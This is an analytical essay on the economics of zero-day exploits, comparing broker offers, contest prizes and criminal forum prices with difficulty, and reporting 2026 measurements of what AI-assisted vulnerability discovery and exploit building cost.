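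The methods are hard to count. Amnesty International notes that NSO sometimes uses "vector" for one particular exploit and sometimes for a whole capability, such as zero-click attacks through WhatsApp. The lawyers in the WhatsApp case asked about Heaven, Eden and Erised, which might count as three methods or as one method that NSO rebuilt twice, and the cost per method is three times as high if they count as one. A method that works on most Android phones should count for more than one that works only on Samsung's, and one that was broken for three months of the year should count as three quarters of a method. Two methods may also share the later links of a chain, in which case the second costs much less than the first.

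Outsiders have almost none of the numbers needed to work out what each method cost NSO. "Tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $90 million, and the figure comes from the winning side's summary of the trial. Nobody outside NSO knows how many methods worked in a given month, which phones and versions they worked on, how NSO divided its budget between iPhone and Android, or how much it spent on exploits from outside suppliers. Spending $20 million on ten methods comes to $2 million each, while spending $90 million on three comes to $30 million each. The lawsuit may be slow to produce more evidence, since The Record reported that NSO failed to comply with several discovery orders and didn't hand over Pegasus's source code.

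Even without an exact level, the calculation could show change over time if one company's figures were available for several years, because most of the counting errors would be the same each year. Hacking Team is probably the best candidate. About 400 gigabytes of its internal files are public, including emails and customer accounts, so a researcher might be able to reconstruct its research spending and which exploits worked in each year. The result would apply to the Flash, Windows and Adobe Reader of 2013 to 2015, which were much easier targets than a current iPhone.

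## Do prices follow the difficulty of the target?

Outsiders rarely see what vendors spend on research, but they can check prices against other evidence. If prices follow difficulty, the price of an exploit should rise when the maker hardens the product and fall when researchers get better at breaking it. It should not change when only the demand for access changes.

Brokers have claimed that their prices follow the difficulty of the target. In 2015 Zerodium offered $1 million for an attack on iOS 9 and explained that the iPhone's software had "the highest cost and complexity of vulnerability exploitation" (Fortune, 2015). The company was advertising for exploits at the time, so its explanation needs checking.

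### Android overtakes the iPhone

On 3 September 2019 Zerodium began offering more for an Android chain ($2.5 million) than for an iPhone chain ($2 million). Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said the reason was that Google and Samsung were improving Android's security with every release, which had made a full chain very hard and slow to build. In VICE's *Exploit Sellers Say There are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*, he said the market was flooded with iPhone exploits, mostly for the Safari browser and iMessage, and that his firm had started refusing some.

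If he was right, prices should have dropped for the kinds of iPhone attack that had become common and held up for the kinds that were still hard. This is roughly what happened. Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million and left the zero-click offer alone. It treated iMessage in the same way, according to iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones*, halving the one-click price to $500,000 while raising the zero-click price to $1.5 million. (CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) puts the $500,000 cut on the zero-click iPhone chain. An Ars Technica report reposted to the mailing list Information Security News gives $2 million as the earlier price too, so CERT-EU probably confused the two.)

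Evidence of a glut came from Google's researchers as well as from a broker. The hacked websites Google exposed that summer had thousands of visitors a week and attacked all of them, using five complete iPhone chains that covered almost every version from iOS 10 to the latest iOS 12. Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs* (2019) said this undermined the belief that such exploits cost $2 million or $3 million and that governments saved them for a few important targets. A group willing to use five chains on every visitor probably didn't find them very scarce.

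But other things had changed besides difficulty. Bekrar blamed the flood on researchers who had switched to iPhone work full time, and more people doing the same work would push the price down even if each exploit took as many hours as before. Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, the director of Crowdfense, told VICE that there were more iPhone chains around but that not all of them were "intelligence-grade". He also described a change in demand, saying that important people were increasingly using Android phones, which made a good Android chain "immediately more valuable".

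His other explanation was that Android comes in so many versions that a chain that works on all of them is almost impossible to find, while an iPhone chain works on most iPhones running the same version. This difficulty is real, but it matters much less to a buyer who already knows which phone the target carries.

It is hard to say how far Android's price had risen, because Zerodium had previously decided Android prices case by case and published none. Five years later the iPhone price was higher again, this time at Crowdfense. The gap between the two phones is only 25 to 40 percent and changes direction from one broker and year to the next, so it is too small to show which phone is harder to hack.

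### Too many iPhone exploits

In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two or three months because it had received too many. The halt covered Safari attacks, sandbox escapes and ways to gain more control once inside the phone. In CyberScoop's *Zero-day broker*, Bekrar said that a spike in supply "means that the security level of that product is decreasing". Zerodium's offer for a Safari attack with a sandbox escape had fallen from $500,000 to $200,000 over the previous two months and was now $0.

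The pattern of cuts supports him up to a point. SecurityWeek reported that Bekrar wrote on Twitter that only two things kept iPhone security from "going to zero": pointer authentication, which guards against tampering with the memory addresses a program uses, and the difficulty of achieving persistence. He expected prices to keep falling for one-click chains without persistence. So prices were weakest for the parts of an exploit chain that researchers could produce in quantity.

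The size of the cut, however, doesn't show how much easier Safari became to exploit. Once a broker has enough Safari exploits for all its customers, another is worth almost nothing to it, even if the seller spent a year finding it. A price of $0 therefore shows that Zerodium had all the Safari exploits it needed. Finding one still took months of work.

Apple may have added to the glut by announcing the previous September that it would open its bug bounty to the public, with rewards of up to $1.5 million. Researchers suggested to CyberScoop that the offer had led more people to look for flaws, and that some of them avoided reporting to Apple because the company was difficult to deal with. If they are right, the price fell because more people were looking.

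Later that month a new version of unc0ver, a tool that lets owners remove Apple's restrictions from their own iPhones, came out with a zero-day in it. *Return of the iOS sandbox escape* (Moro, 2020) reports that it was the first such tool to use one since 2014. Moro works for Synacktiv, a French security firm that already knew about the flaw. The tool's makers gave away something brokers had been paying for, which is consistent with a glut. But the title of Moro's article suggests that an old weakness had come back, so part of the glut may have come from a mistake by Apple rather than from a general decline in the iPhone's security.

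### The rises of 2024

Crowdfense raised its top iPhone offer from $3 million to $7 million, and the usual explanation was stronger security. Paganini (2024), in *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program*, wrote that software makers had made it harder to find flaws that get past their protections. According to CXOToday's *Zero-day Exploits Get Costlier*, a decade earlier a single researcher could find several zero-days and build an exploit, but the same job now took a team.

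If new protections alone explain the rise in prices, prices should have risen most for the products that gained the most protections. They did rise for phones and browsers, and hardly at all for Windows and web servers. TrendAI gives Zerodium's last offer for a Chrome chain as $500,000, compared with Crowdfense's $1.5 million, while both firms' top offer for Apache and Microsoft web servers was $500,000. But spyware customers most want to hack phones and browsers, so rising demand would have produced the same pattern, and a price list isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

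Crowdfense's prices for single links give some idea of how much of a chain's price could be due to hardening. Hardening usually adds links to a chain, so it should raise the price by about what the extra links cost. In 2024 Crowdfense offered $200,000 for running code in Safari and up to $400,000 for escaping its sandbox. It offered up to $3.5 million for a Safari chain that also took control of the phone, which leaves $2.9 million for the last link and the work of joining all three. It offered $100,000 for the same last step on Windows. Unless taking over the core of an iPhone is 29 times as hard, much of the $2.9 million is a premium for a complete attack, because a government needs all three links to read anyone's messages.

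### The same phone and a different buyer

The best way to separate the effects of demand and difficulty on price is to find a case where only one of them differs. Two offers from September 2023 come close. Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for an iPhone exploit, while Zerodium was offering $2 million for one against the same phone. If difficulty alone set prices, the two offers would have been similar.

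CPO Magazine's *Russian Firm Looks to Corner the Market on Mobile Zero-Day Exploits* collected several explanations for Operation Zero's $20 million offer. Sergey Zelenyuk, who runs the firm, said that his competitors hadn't updated their public prices for some time and already paid more in private. He was probably right in part, because Crowdfense raised its price to $7 million about six months later, but Operation Zero's offer was still nearly three times as high. CXOToday attributed Russia's higher prices to the war in Ukraine and the sanctions that followed. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, called $20 million "an irrationally high offer" and warned that working with the firm would break existing American sanctions on Russia, so part of the price may be a premium for legal risk. Operation Zero may also never have intended to pay anything close to $20 million.

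Operation Zero's other offers make the last possibility easier to believe. CyberInsider reports that it has also offered up to $2.5 million for Android chains and $2 million for zero-click iPhone attacks, the same prices as on Zerodium's last list. If one broker has offered both $2 million and $20 million for the same phone, neither figure can be a careful estimate of how hard the phone is to hack.

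The firm's offers for Telegram in March 2025 have a similar problem. It offered $500,000 for a one-click attack and $1.5 million for a zero-click one, the same sums Zerodium had offered for iMessage attacks in September 2019. Separate estimates of difficulty, made for different programs five and a half years apart, would be unlikely to match exactly, so Operation Zero had probably adopted a going rate for messaging apps. The zero-click attack costs three times as much in both cases, which makes sense as a difference in difficulty. But difficulty can't explain why a Russian broker singled out Telegram. CyberInsider points to operations that Russian intelligence services are believed to run through the app.

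### Cheap ways into companies

If difficulty alone set prices, exploits for easy targets would be cheap, and the low prices of exploits for firewalls and other edge devices seem to fit. The consultancy TrustedSec says that network equipment takes less skill to exploit, and that edge devices offer a bigger reward because they get few updates and little monitoring. Attackers use edge-device exploits heavily. TrendAI counts four major campaigns within 18 months against Ivanti's remote-access product, which has only about 33,000 installations worldwide.

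Prices on criminal forums are similar to the brokers' $100,000 to $200,000 for a firewall exploit. Sellers there ask $50,000 to $100,000 or more for zero-days in corporate equipment, according to the Russian security company Bi.Zone in CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). These prices are consistent with a market that has many capable sellers.

Demand still matters, because heavy use of an exploit doesn't mean that many people are bidding for one. A hacking group that finds its own bugs or uses n-days isn't a buyer. TrendAI studied files leaked from the computer of a hacker who it thinks was probably aligned with China. It found both free and custom tools, and concluded that the hacker had limited resources and treated edge exploits as expendable. Attackers like this add to the number of break-ins without raising the price that Crowdfense pays.

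Google's yearly counts of zero-days used in real attacks are a rough check on which targets attackers choose. Google counted a record 106 in 2021, fewer than 65 in 2022, 97 in 2023 (Stone and Sadowski, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*) and 90 in 2025. The Record reports that attacks on security software and appliances were the main reason for the growth in attacks on business technology in 2023. If phones were becoming harder to hack, attackers would probably shift towards these cheap targets. But spyware vendors kept paying for phone and browser attacks, and Google attributed to them 13 of the 17 zero-days used against its own products and Android devices in 2023.

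The yearly total is a poor measure of difficulty because it goes up when more attackers try and when defenders get better at catching them. The fall from 106 to 90 over four years could come from harder targets or from stealthier attackers.

### What hacking contests pay

Contest prizes are a useful comparison because the organiser of Pwn2Own has no government customers. The table compares the prizes that TrendAI lists for its 2023 and 2024 contests with Crowdfense's top offers in early 2026. The last column shows Crowdfense's offer divided by the highest prize.

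| Target | Contest prize | Crowdfense's top offer | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, full chain | $150,000–250,000 | $7M | 28 |
| Chrome on a desktop, full chain | $85,000–200,000 | $1.5M | 7.5 |
| Firefox, full chain | $85,000–200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 |
| Escape from a virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 | $500,000 | 2 |
| Windows, gaining more control once inside | $30,000–90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 |
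| Home router | $3,000–25,000 | $50,000 | 2 |

The targets fall in nearly the same order in both columns, with phones at the top and routers at the bottom. The only real difference is that, relative to what each pays for Chrome, the contest pays more than Crowdfense for an escape from a virtual machine (a simulated computer that should be sealed off from the machine it runs on). So two buyers with different purposes agree fairly well about which targets are harder.

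Prizes and Crowdfense's offers differ on how much harder phones are to hack than routers. The top phone prize is ten times the top router prize, while Crowdfense's phone offer is 140 times its router offer. Part of the gap comes from the extra work that a zero-click attack takes. Chrome and Firefox are a cleaner comparison. TrendAI lists their prizes in one range, with the top about 2.4 times the bottom, so difficulty probably accounts for less than half of Crowdfense's fivefold price difference between them. Most of the rest is likely due to Chrome's larger number of users.

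Contest prizes aren't a pure measure of difficulty either. TrendAI says its bug-buying programme also considers how widely people use a product, and contests have limited budgets. TrendAI's 2024 Vancouver contest paid out about $1.1 million, less than a sixth of Crowdfense's top price for one iPhone chain. Its Ireland contest paid $1.2 million in 2026, according to SecurityWeek, only slightly more than the $1.07 million it paid in 2024. With a budget that size, an organiser has to keep its prizes close together, however hard phones become to hack.

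### How long exploits last and how long they take to build

RAND's 2017 study of just over 200 zero-days remains the best public data on secret exploits, though the data end in 2016. Once exploit developers had a usable bug, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. At an illustrative $1,000 a day, that is $22,000 of labour, about half of what Hacking Team was paying for a Flash exploit in those years. Prices and building costs may therefore have been reasonably close then, at least for an easy target. The 22 days exclude the search for the bug, which can take far longer and often fails.

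The other measurement was how long exploits last, which matters because harder bugs are supposed to stay secret for longer. RAND found no characteristic of a vulnerability that reliably predicted how long it would last. Two hundred exploits spread over many products may be too few to reveal one, but the study doesn't support the idea that harder bugs last longer.

Later evidence suggests that exploits take longer to build and that vulnerabilities may not stay secret as long. But the six to eighteen months that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave in 2025 seem to include the time spent finding the bug, so comparing that range with the earlier figure of 22 days overstates the effect of hardening by an unknown amount.

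Bi.Zone examined zero-day exploits that criminals advertised between January and October 2026. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that the company could check 70 percent of them for a public description, and that 77 percent of those still had none by November. The other 23 percent had one within ten months, while outsiders disclosed only about 6 percent of RAND's stockpile in a year.

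The comparison is rough. Some advertisements are probably fake, a vague one can match the wrong bug, and criminals expose their exploits by using them widely. If exploits now become known sooner, that alone should lower prices.

### Apple doubles its reward

Software makers also pay for some of the same work through bounties. In autumn 2025, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million for exploit chains that achieve what commercial spyware does. Bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts the phone to protect likely targets, and for finding bugs in test versions can bring the total above $5 million. Apple had just built new memory protections into its latest iPhones, so the higher award could reflect harder work.

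Some of the other increases don't fit that explanation. Apple raised rewards in many categories at once, including $1 million for broad access to other people's iCloud accounts and $100,000 for completely bypassing Gatekeeper, which checks the programs people download to their Macs. Memory protections in a new iPhone don't make either attack harder. Apple says nobody has ever demonstrated an exploit in either category, so it had no successful attacks from which to judge their difficulty. The tenfold gap between the two rewards more likely reflects how much damage each attack would do to Apple's customers.

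Competition with brokers explains Apple's top award quite well. In 2019 Apple's basic maximum was $1 million, a third of Crowdfense's $3 million. After the increase it was $2 million, or 29 percent of Crowdfense's $7 million, so Apple had roughly kept its place in the market. The comparison doesn't rule out difficulty, since hardening may have pushed both prices up. But a company that wanted only to keep researchers from selling to spyware vendors would have acted in much the same way.

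Apple doesn't need to match the brokers' prices, because many researchers will take less money for a safe sale. An unclaimed $2 million bounty still wouldn't prove that an iPhone exploit chain costs more than that to build because, as Ozment pointed out, a maker never hears about bugs that sell for more elsewhere.

### Prices on a criminal forum

The best study of whether exploit prices relate to anything else covers much cheaper exploits, mostly n-days. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months gaining admission to a Russian criminal forum, which he calls RuMarket. He collected records of its trade from July 2010 to April 2017 and matched them with data from the security company Symantec on which exploits attackers had used on a large scale. He found 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, sold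 in 38 packages.

Individual exploits cost between about $150 and $8,000. When a package held several, he divided its price equally among them. Among exploits sold on their own or in small bundles, those for Microsoft Office averaged about $3,200 and those for Flash about $570. The standard scoring system for vulnerabilities rated 55 of the 57 as needing little or moderate effort to exploit, so prices varied more than fiftyfold while rated difficulty hardly varied. The ratings are coarse and surely miss some real differences in difficulty, but other causes could still explain much of the variation in price.

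Age was one of those causes. A Java exploit that was 1 percent older when it came on the market cost about 1.4 percent less, while exploits for Microsoft and Adobe software kept nearly all their value. Browsers had begun blocking Java in 2013, so an old Java exploit probably reached fewer victims each year. Hardening can therefore lower the price of existing exploits while making new ones harder to build. Allodi's fullest model, which used only age and the maker of the software, explained a little under 40 percent of the variation in price. The seller also made a considerable difference to the price.

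Allodi then asked whether prices affected attacks. Of the 78 exploits that had been on the forum for at least a year, attackers had used 66 on a large scale. Other things being equal, exploits in a package that cost twice as much had about half the odds of being widely used, and exploits whose advertisement drew twice as many replies had about twice the odds. These estimates are uncertain because only 12 exploits had not been widely used, and he warns that they show correlation, not causation. A high price may put off criminals who want to infect as many computers as possible, or expensive exploits may go to careful buyers whose attacks Symantec didn't see.

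A recent case fits the idea of careful buyers. According to CNews' *Эксплоит для RD Web Access продают в даркнете за $200 тысяч* (2026), Bi.Zone believes a spying group called Paper Werewolf paid $80,000 on a criminal forum for an exploit for WinRAR, a file compression program, and used it against Russian companies. That is ten times the highest price in Allodi's data. A group that wants the files of a few chosen companies can afford that price, but a criminal who earns a few dollars from each infected computer usually can't.

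## How much does AI-assisted exploit work cost when measured directly?

Prices on criminal forums and brokers' lists reflect difficulty along with everything else a buyer cares about. In 2026, AI companies, security firms and academic groups began publishing what they paid for the AI that found a flaw or wrote an exploit, which is closer to the cost of production. Some of these figures cover only the attempt that worked, and most leave out the cost of having people check the results. Most also use the prices that AI companies charge their customers, which may differ from the cost of running the computers.

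### Finding a flaw

The most quoted figure comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in spring 2026. The flaw lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the run that found it cost under $50, but added that this number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding.

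Mythos Preview also searched FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. In June the start-up depthfirst reported finding 21 new flaws in the same program for about $1,000 of computing, or $48 each. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* treats the $10,000 as the cost of finding a single old flaw, but those runs also found several others. Anthropic didn't say how many, so the difference in cost per flaw could be more or less than tenfold.

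The $20 figure for WordPress is based on many more flaws. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security spent three days building a system that found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plug-ins in 72 hours of scanning. In Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, Steven Yu of TrendAI put the average cost at about $20 per flaw. He warned that the figure depends heavily on the code, and that WordPress plug-ins vary enormously in quality because solo volunteers maintain many of them.

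Yu's team also spent 30 to 60 minutes checking each flaw by hand. At an illustrative $200 an hour, that adds $100 to $200 per flaw, or five to ten times the $20 AI bill. That $20 is hard to match with the system's log, which recorded about 222 million tokens (the chunks of text AI companies charge for). Three hundred flaws at $20 each come to $6,000, or $27 per million tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the more expensive public models at the time, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Either the system used a more expensive model, or the $20 includes costs that the log didn't record.

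*The falling cost of a hack*, from Xint, a company that sells AI vulnerability scanning, measures how quickly the cost of finding one flaw fell. The flaw was a critical zero-day in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and was not in the models' training data. In the first test, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

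The tenfold drop between July and September was measured on a single flaw. The speed of the earlier fall is unclear, because the failed run shows only that $350 wasn't enough, and Xint dates that run to May in one place and to "eight months ago" in another. Xint also knew that the flaw was there, whereas an attacker searching new code doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to investigate every false lead.

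Academic tests on easier targets have produced typical costs of between a few cents and about $11:

- *Small software packages.* *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of 8.9 cents per package for a system that attacks add-ons for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Dividing the total bill by the number of working exploits gives only 5 cents each, because some packages yielded several.
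- *Flaws that another tool has flagged.* *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) gives 97 cents per flaw, failures included. The most expensive case cost $3.49.
- *Known flaws in the Linux kernel.* In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI system tried to reproduce 100 of them at an average of $4 per attempt. It succeeded with 56, so each success cost about $7.
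- *Mobile apps.* *MobileCybench* (2026) puts the bill for 500 runs at $6,973, with a median of $10.95. This is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it finds anything.

Cheaper models lower these figures further. The security firm Forescout found that the open-source model DeepSeek 3.2 could do basic tasks for less than $0.70 across the whole test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*.

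The main figures for finding or reproducing flaws are below. None of them includes human checking.

| Target | Result | AI bill | AI cost each | Failed runs included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, successful run only | One flaw | Under $50 | Under $50 | No | Carlini and colleagues |
| OpenBSD, whole search | Several dozen findings | Under $20,000 | Under $417–833 | Yes | Carlini and colleagues |
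| FFmpeg, depthfirst | 21 flaws | About $1,000 | $48 | Probably | AI Central |
| WordPress plug-ins | Over 300 flaws | About $6,000 (implied) | $20 | Probably | Help Net Security |
| Chrome's V8, September | One flaw, known to the testers | $4.24 | $4.24 | No | Xint |
| Linux kernel | 56 known flaws reproduced | About $400 | $7 | Yes | *Patch-to-PoC* |

### What a confirmed flaw costs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, who wrote the "bugonomics" paper that divided up the OpenBSD bill, set out how to get from an AI bill to the cost of something useful. They start with generation, which is the number of runs multiplied by what each run spends on tokens, plus the cost of computers and tools. Then comes validation, the time experts spend deciding whether each candidate is real. Validation applies to every candidate, including the false ones, but only the real ones count in the result:

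*Cost per confirmed flaw = (generation + validation) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed)*

Many confirmed flaws are of no use to an attacker. To get the cost of an exploitable one, someone has to investigate each confirmed flaw, and the total is then spread over the few that pass:

*Cost per exploitable flaw = (generation + validation + proof of impact) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed × share exploitable)*

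Suppose 1,000 runs at $20 each produce 200 candidates. An expert who costs $200 an hour spends one hour on each candidate, and a quarter are real, which leaves 50 flaws. The expert then spends ten hours on each flaw, and a fifth are exploitable, which leaves ten. The last column shows the same campaign if AI cost a tenth as much.

| Illustrative campaign | AI at $20 a run | AI at $2 a run |
|---|---|---|
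| Generation | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Validation of 200 candidates | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Cost per confirmed flaw** | **$1,200** | **$840** |
| Proof of impact for 50 flaws | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Cost per exploitable flaw** | **$16,000** | **$14,200** |

The AI cost of $100 per candidate in this campaign is accurate, but each exploitable flaw cost 160 times that. Cutting the AI bill by 90 percent would lower the cost of an exploitable flaw by only 11 percent, because most of the money goes to experts. The cost would fall much faster if AI took over the experts' work, as it already has for some kinds of flaw. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors reliably, and they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, so checking a memory flaw can cost almost nothing. No such tool exists for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in.

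The share of reports confirmed also depends on what counts as a success. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced 112 reports about Firefox. Carlini and colleagues say all were true positives, while Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro count 22 accepted vulnerabilities, or about 20 percent. Both can be right, since a real bug isn't necessarily a security flaw, but the cost per success is about five times as high on the second count.

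The three researchers say outsiders can't fill in these equations for the Mythos Preview or Firefox campaigns, because the public reports leave out the hours spent on checking. They also expect the public record to make AI look more effective than it is, since companies rarely publicise failed campaigns. They wrote their full model for defenders, so it adds the cost of preparing and shipping fixes. Someone selling exploits avoids that cost but has to pay for reliability, stealth and upkeep, which the equations omit.

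### Building, chaining and upkeep

The best evidence on the cost of building exploits comes from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which measured two stages on the same flaws. The researchers gave Mythos Preview the material an attacker would have had on patch day for 21 recently patched flaws in the Windows kernel. The model produced working crashes for 18 of them for about $2,200, or $120 each. Going on to gain full control of the machine cost $15,700 and worked for eight, or about $2,000 each. Each working exploit therefore cost about 16 times as much as each crash, even though the patches had already shown where to look.

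At $1,000 a day, RAND's median of 22 days to build an exploit comes to $22,000, about 11 times the AI bill. But RAND's exploits were presumably meant for real targets, while the Windows exploits only had to work on a test machine running one version of the system.

Carlini and colleagues report similar costs for two Linux exploits that also began from known flaws, one under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. The two came from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded. If all the attempts cost about the same, counting the failures could nearly double the cost per successful exploit. But the team chose these two because they best showed the model's abilities, so they may have been harder and more expensive than the others.

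The cost of building exploits also seems to have fallen sharply from one model to the next. According to Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox with Opus 4.6 cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic noted that the exploit it described worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, again with some protections removed, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Its tokens cost five times as much as Opus 4.6's, so if it made as many attempts and used as many tokens in each, the bill would have been about $20,000, or $110 per success, roughly an eighteenth of the earlier cost. That bill is a guess, and the 181 successes came from repeated attempts on one set of flaws.

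Exploits for known V8 flaws also have a public price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional hints, reached the highest level on 21 of 41 V8 flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on two. It quotes a speaker who said Google might pay up to $10,000 for such an exploit if none was publicly known.

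In April 2026 Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron used Opus 4.6 to build a two-flaw attack on the chat program Discord, which contained a copy of Chrome nine major versions out of date. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the work took $2,283 in tokens, including 27 failed approaches, and about 20 hours of his time getting the model unstuck. At $200 an hour his time was worth $4,000, so the AI accounted for a little over a third of the total cost. Both flaws were already public, and Discord's main window lacked the sandbox that would normally have required a third flaw.

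Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had built an exploit for the part of a recent version of Chrome that displays web pages, with only "limited nudges". If that is typical, the 20-hour figure is falling too.

The closest match to an exploit on a broker's list comes from the start-up XBOW. In six days it used GPT-5.6 Sol to build a full chain for Chrome on Windows from three previously unreported flaws. According to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Register, the AI cost about $40,000 and Google paid XBOW a $250,000 reward. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, checked the model's conclusions and decided which flaws to combine. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW said this took a good deal of human expertise and judgement. If four people worked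 eight-hour days at $200 an hour for all six days, their time would have cost another $38,400, about as much as the AI.

*Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security firm Calif, describes an earlier Chrome chain of five flaws that the firm built between March and June 2026, mostly with AI tools. The chain took three months of part-time work and earned $117,000 in rewards. One person working half time for three months would put in about 260 hours, worth $52,000 at the same rate. The difference between three months and six days suggests that chaining got cheaper during 2026, but the two teams built different chains and may have differed greatly in size.

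| Exploit | Starting point | AI bill | Failed attempts included? | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, two crude exploits, protections removed | Flaws the model had found | About $4,000 | Yes | Not costed |
| Linux, two exploits | Known flaws | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | No | None during building |
| Windows, eight exploits | Patched flaws | $15,700 | Probably | Not costed |
| Old Chrome inside Discord | Known flaws | $2,283 | Yes | About 20 hours |
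| Current Chrome on Windows, full chain | New flaws | About $40,000 | For this chain | Substantial, not costed |

The exploits in the first three rows cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each but did very different things. In early 2026, about $2,000 bought a crude exploit against a weakened browser, and by June it bought full control of a Windows machine with its defences on.

The cost of chaining alone is still unknown, since XBOW's $40,000 covers finding the flaws, building the exploits and chaining them together. Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two to four flaws, but Carlini and colleagues don't report what they cost. None of these figures covers a zero-click chain against a current phone, the product with the highest price on every broker's list.

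There also appears to be no public figure for how AI affects the cost of maintaining an exploit, which matters a great deal to buyers. *What Is a Bug Worth?* reports exploit developer Mark Dowd's point that an exploit nobody can maintain loses value steadily and may not be worth building. If an update only moves things around in memory, repairing the exploit is probably similar to building one from a known flaw, which AI does for a couple of thousand dollars. If the update fixes the flaw itself, the seller probably has to pay to find another flaw and build an exploit for it. AI could make each repair cheaper but also help software makers force repairs more often, so the monthly cost could rise or fall.

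### A $50 run and a $2.5 million offer

Live in the Future's *Zero-Day Exploits Used to Cost $2.5 Million. AI Finds Them for $50* compares the cost of the OpenBSD run with Zerodium's top offer for an Android chain and concludes that costs have fallen 50,000-fold. The division is correct, but the two numbers are hardly comparable, because one is the cost of looking for bugs and the other is the price a buyer offered for an exploit chain against a different system.

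The $50 is the cost of one run out of a thousand, chosen after it had succeeded. The whole search cost $20,000, which reduces the ratio from 50,000 to 125. The run also produced only a way to crash an OpenBSD machine, while Zerodium wanted an exploit that could take over an Android phone without a click and keep control after a restart. That would require finding several more flaws in a different system, building an exploit for each and joining them together. On the Windows kernel, going from a crash to full control alone multiplied the AI cost by 16.

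The $2.5 million was the most that a broker said it would pay for an exclusive, working chain, not a cost. The broker appears to have closed more than a year before the OpenBSD search.

The same method would have shown a collapse in costs long before AI. Charlie Miller found his Linux flaw one evening in 2005. If he worked four hours at $200 an hour, his search cost $800, about 3,000 times less than Zerodium's offer. Like the $50, the $800 covers only the successful search.

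Live in the Future then calculates that $100 million would buy about 350,000 working exploits. It divides the money into $50 searches and applies a 17.5 percent success rate from a benchmark. This assumes that every search finds a flaw, but a thousand searches of OpenBSD produced several dozen findings. The article concedes that the benchmark used known flaws, and that the ratio would drop to 5,000 if an exploit cost $500.

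XBOW's Chrome chain allows a fairer comparison because brokers list nearly the same product. It cost roughly $80,000 including the illustrative labour, which is about a nineteenth of Crowdfense's $1.5 million offer and a sixth of Zerodium's last offer of $500,000. These ratios still compare a cost with an offer, and a broker would probably want an exploit more reliable than a demonstration.

Comparing the cost of AI-assisted work with the cost of working by hand gives a smaller ratio still. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said a zero-day exploit takes six to eighteen months. At 160 hours a month and $200 an hour, that comes to $192,000 to $576,000, or roughly two to seven times XBOW's $80,000. The $80,000 depends on a guess at the size of XBOW's team. The older estimate is also for a single exploit, and a chain of three would presumably have taken longer by hand, making the saving larger.

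## Have exploit prices moved since AI began finding vulnerabilities?

If exploit prices follow costs, they should have started to fall in 2026. Xint's AI bill for finding one Chrome flaw, for example, dropped about tenfold between July and September. A reasonable dividing line is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AI systems had found flaws before then, but in July notable organisations published about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities, five times the monthly record from before the announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress.

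### Criminal forums

In August 2026 Bi.Zone said that exploit prices on criminal forums had stayed level, without sharp swings. CNews reported that exploits fell from 18 percent of the forums' advertisements in 2025 to 13 percent in 2026.

Bi.Zone attributes the drop in advertisements to repeated blocking of the big forums, which has driven sellers into private channels. Supply and demand shrinking together could also explain fewer advertisements at the same price, but Bi.Zone says demand is steady. Well-known AI tools can't yet write a complete working exploit, it says, so attackers still have to buy from specialists.

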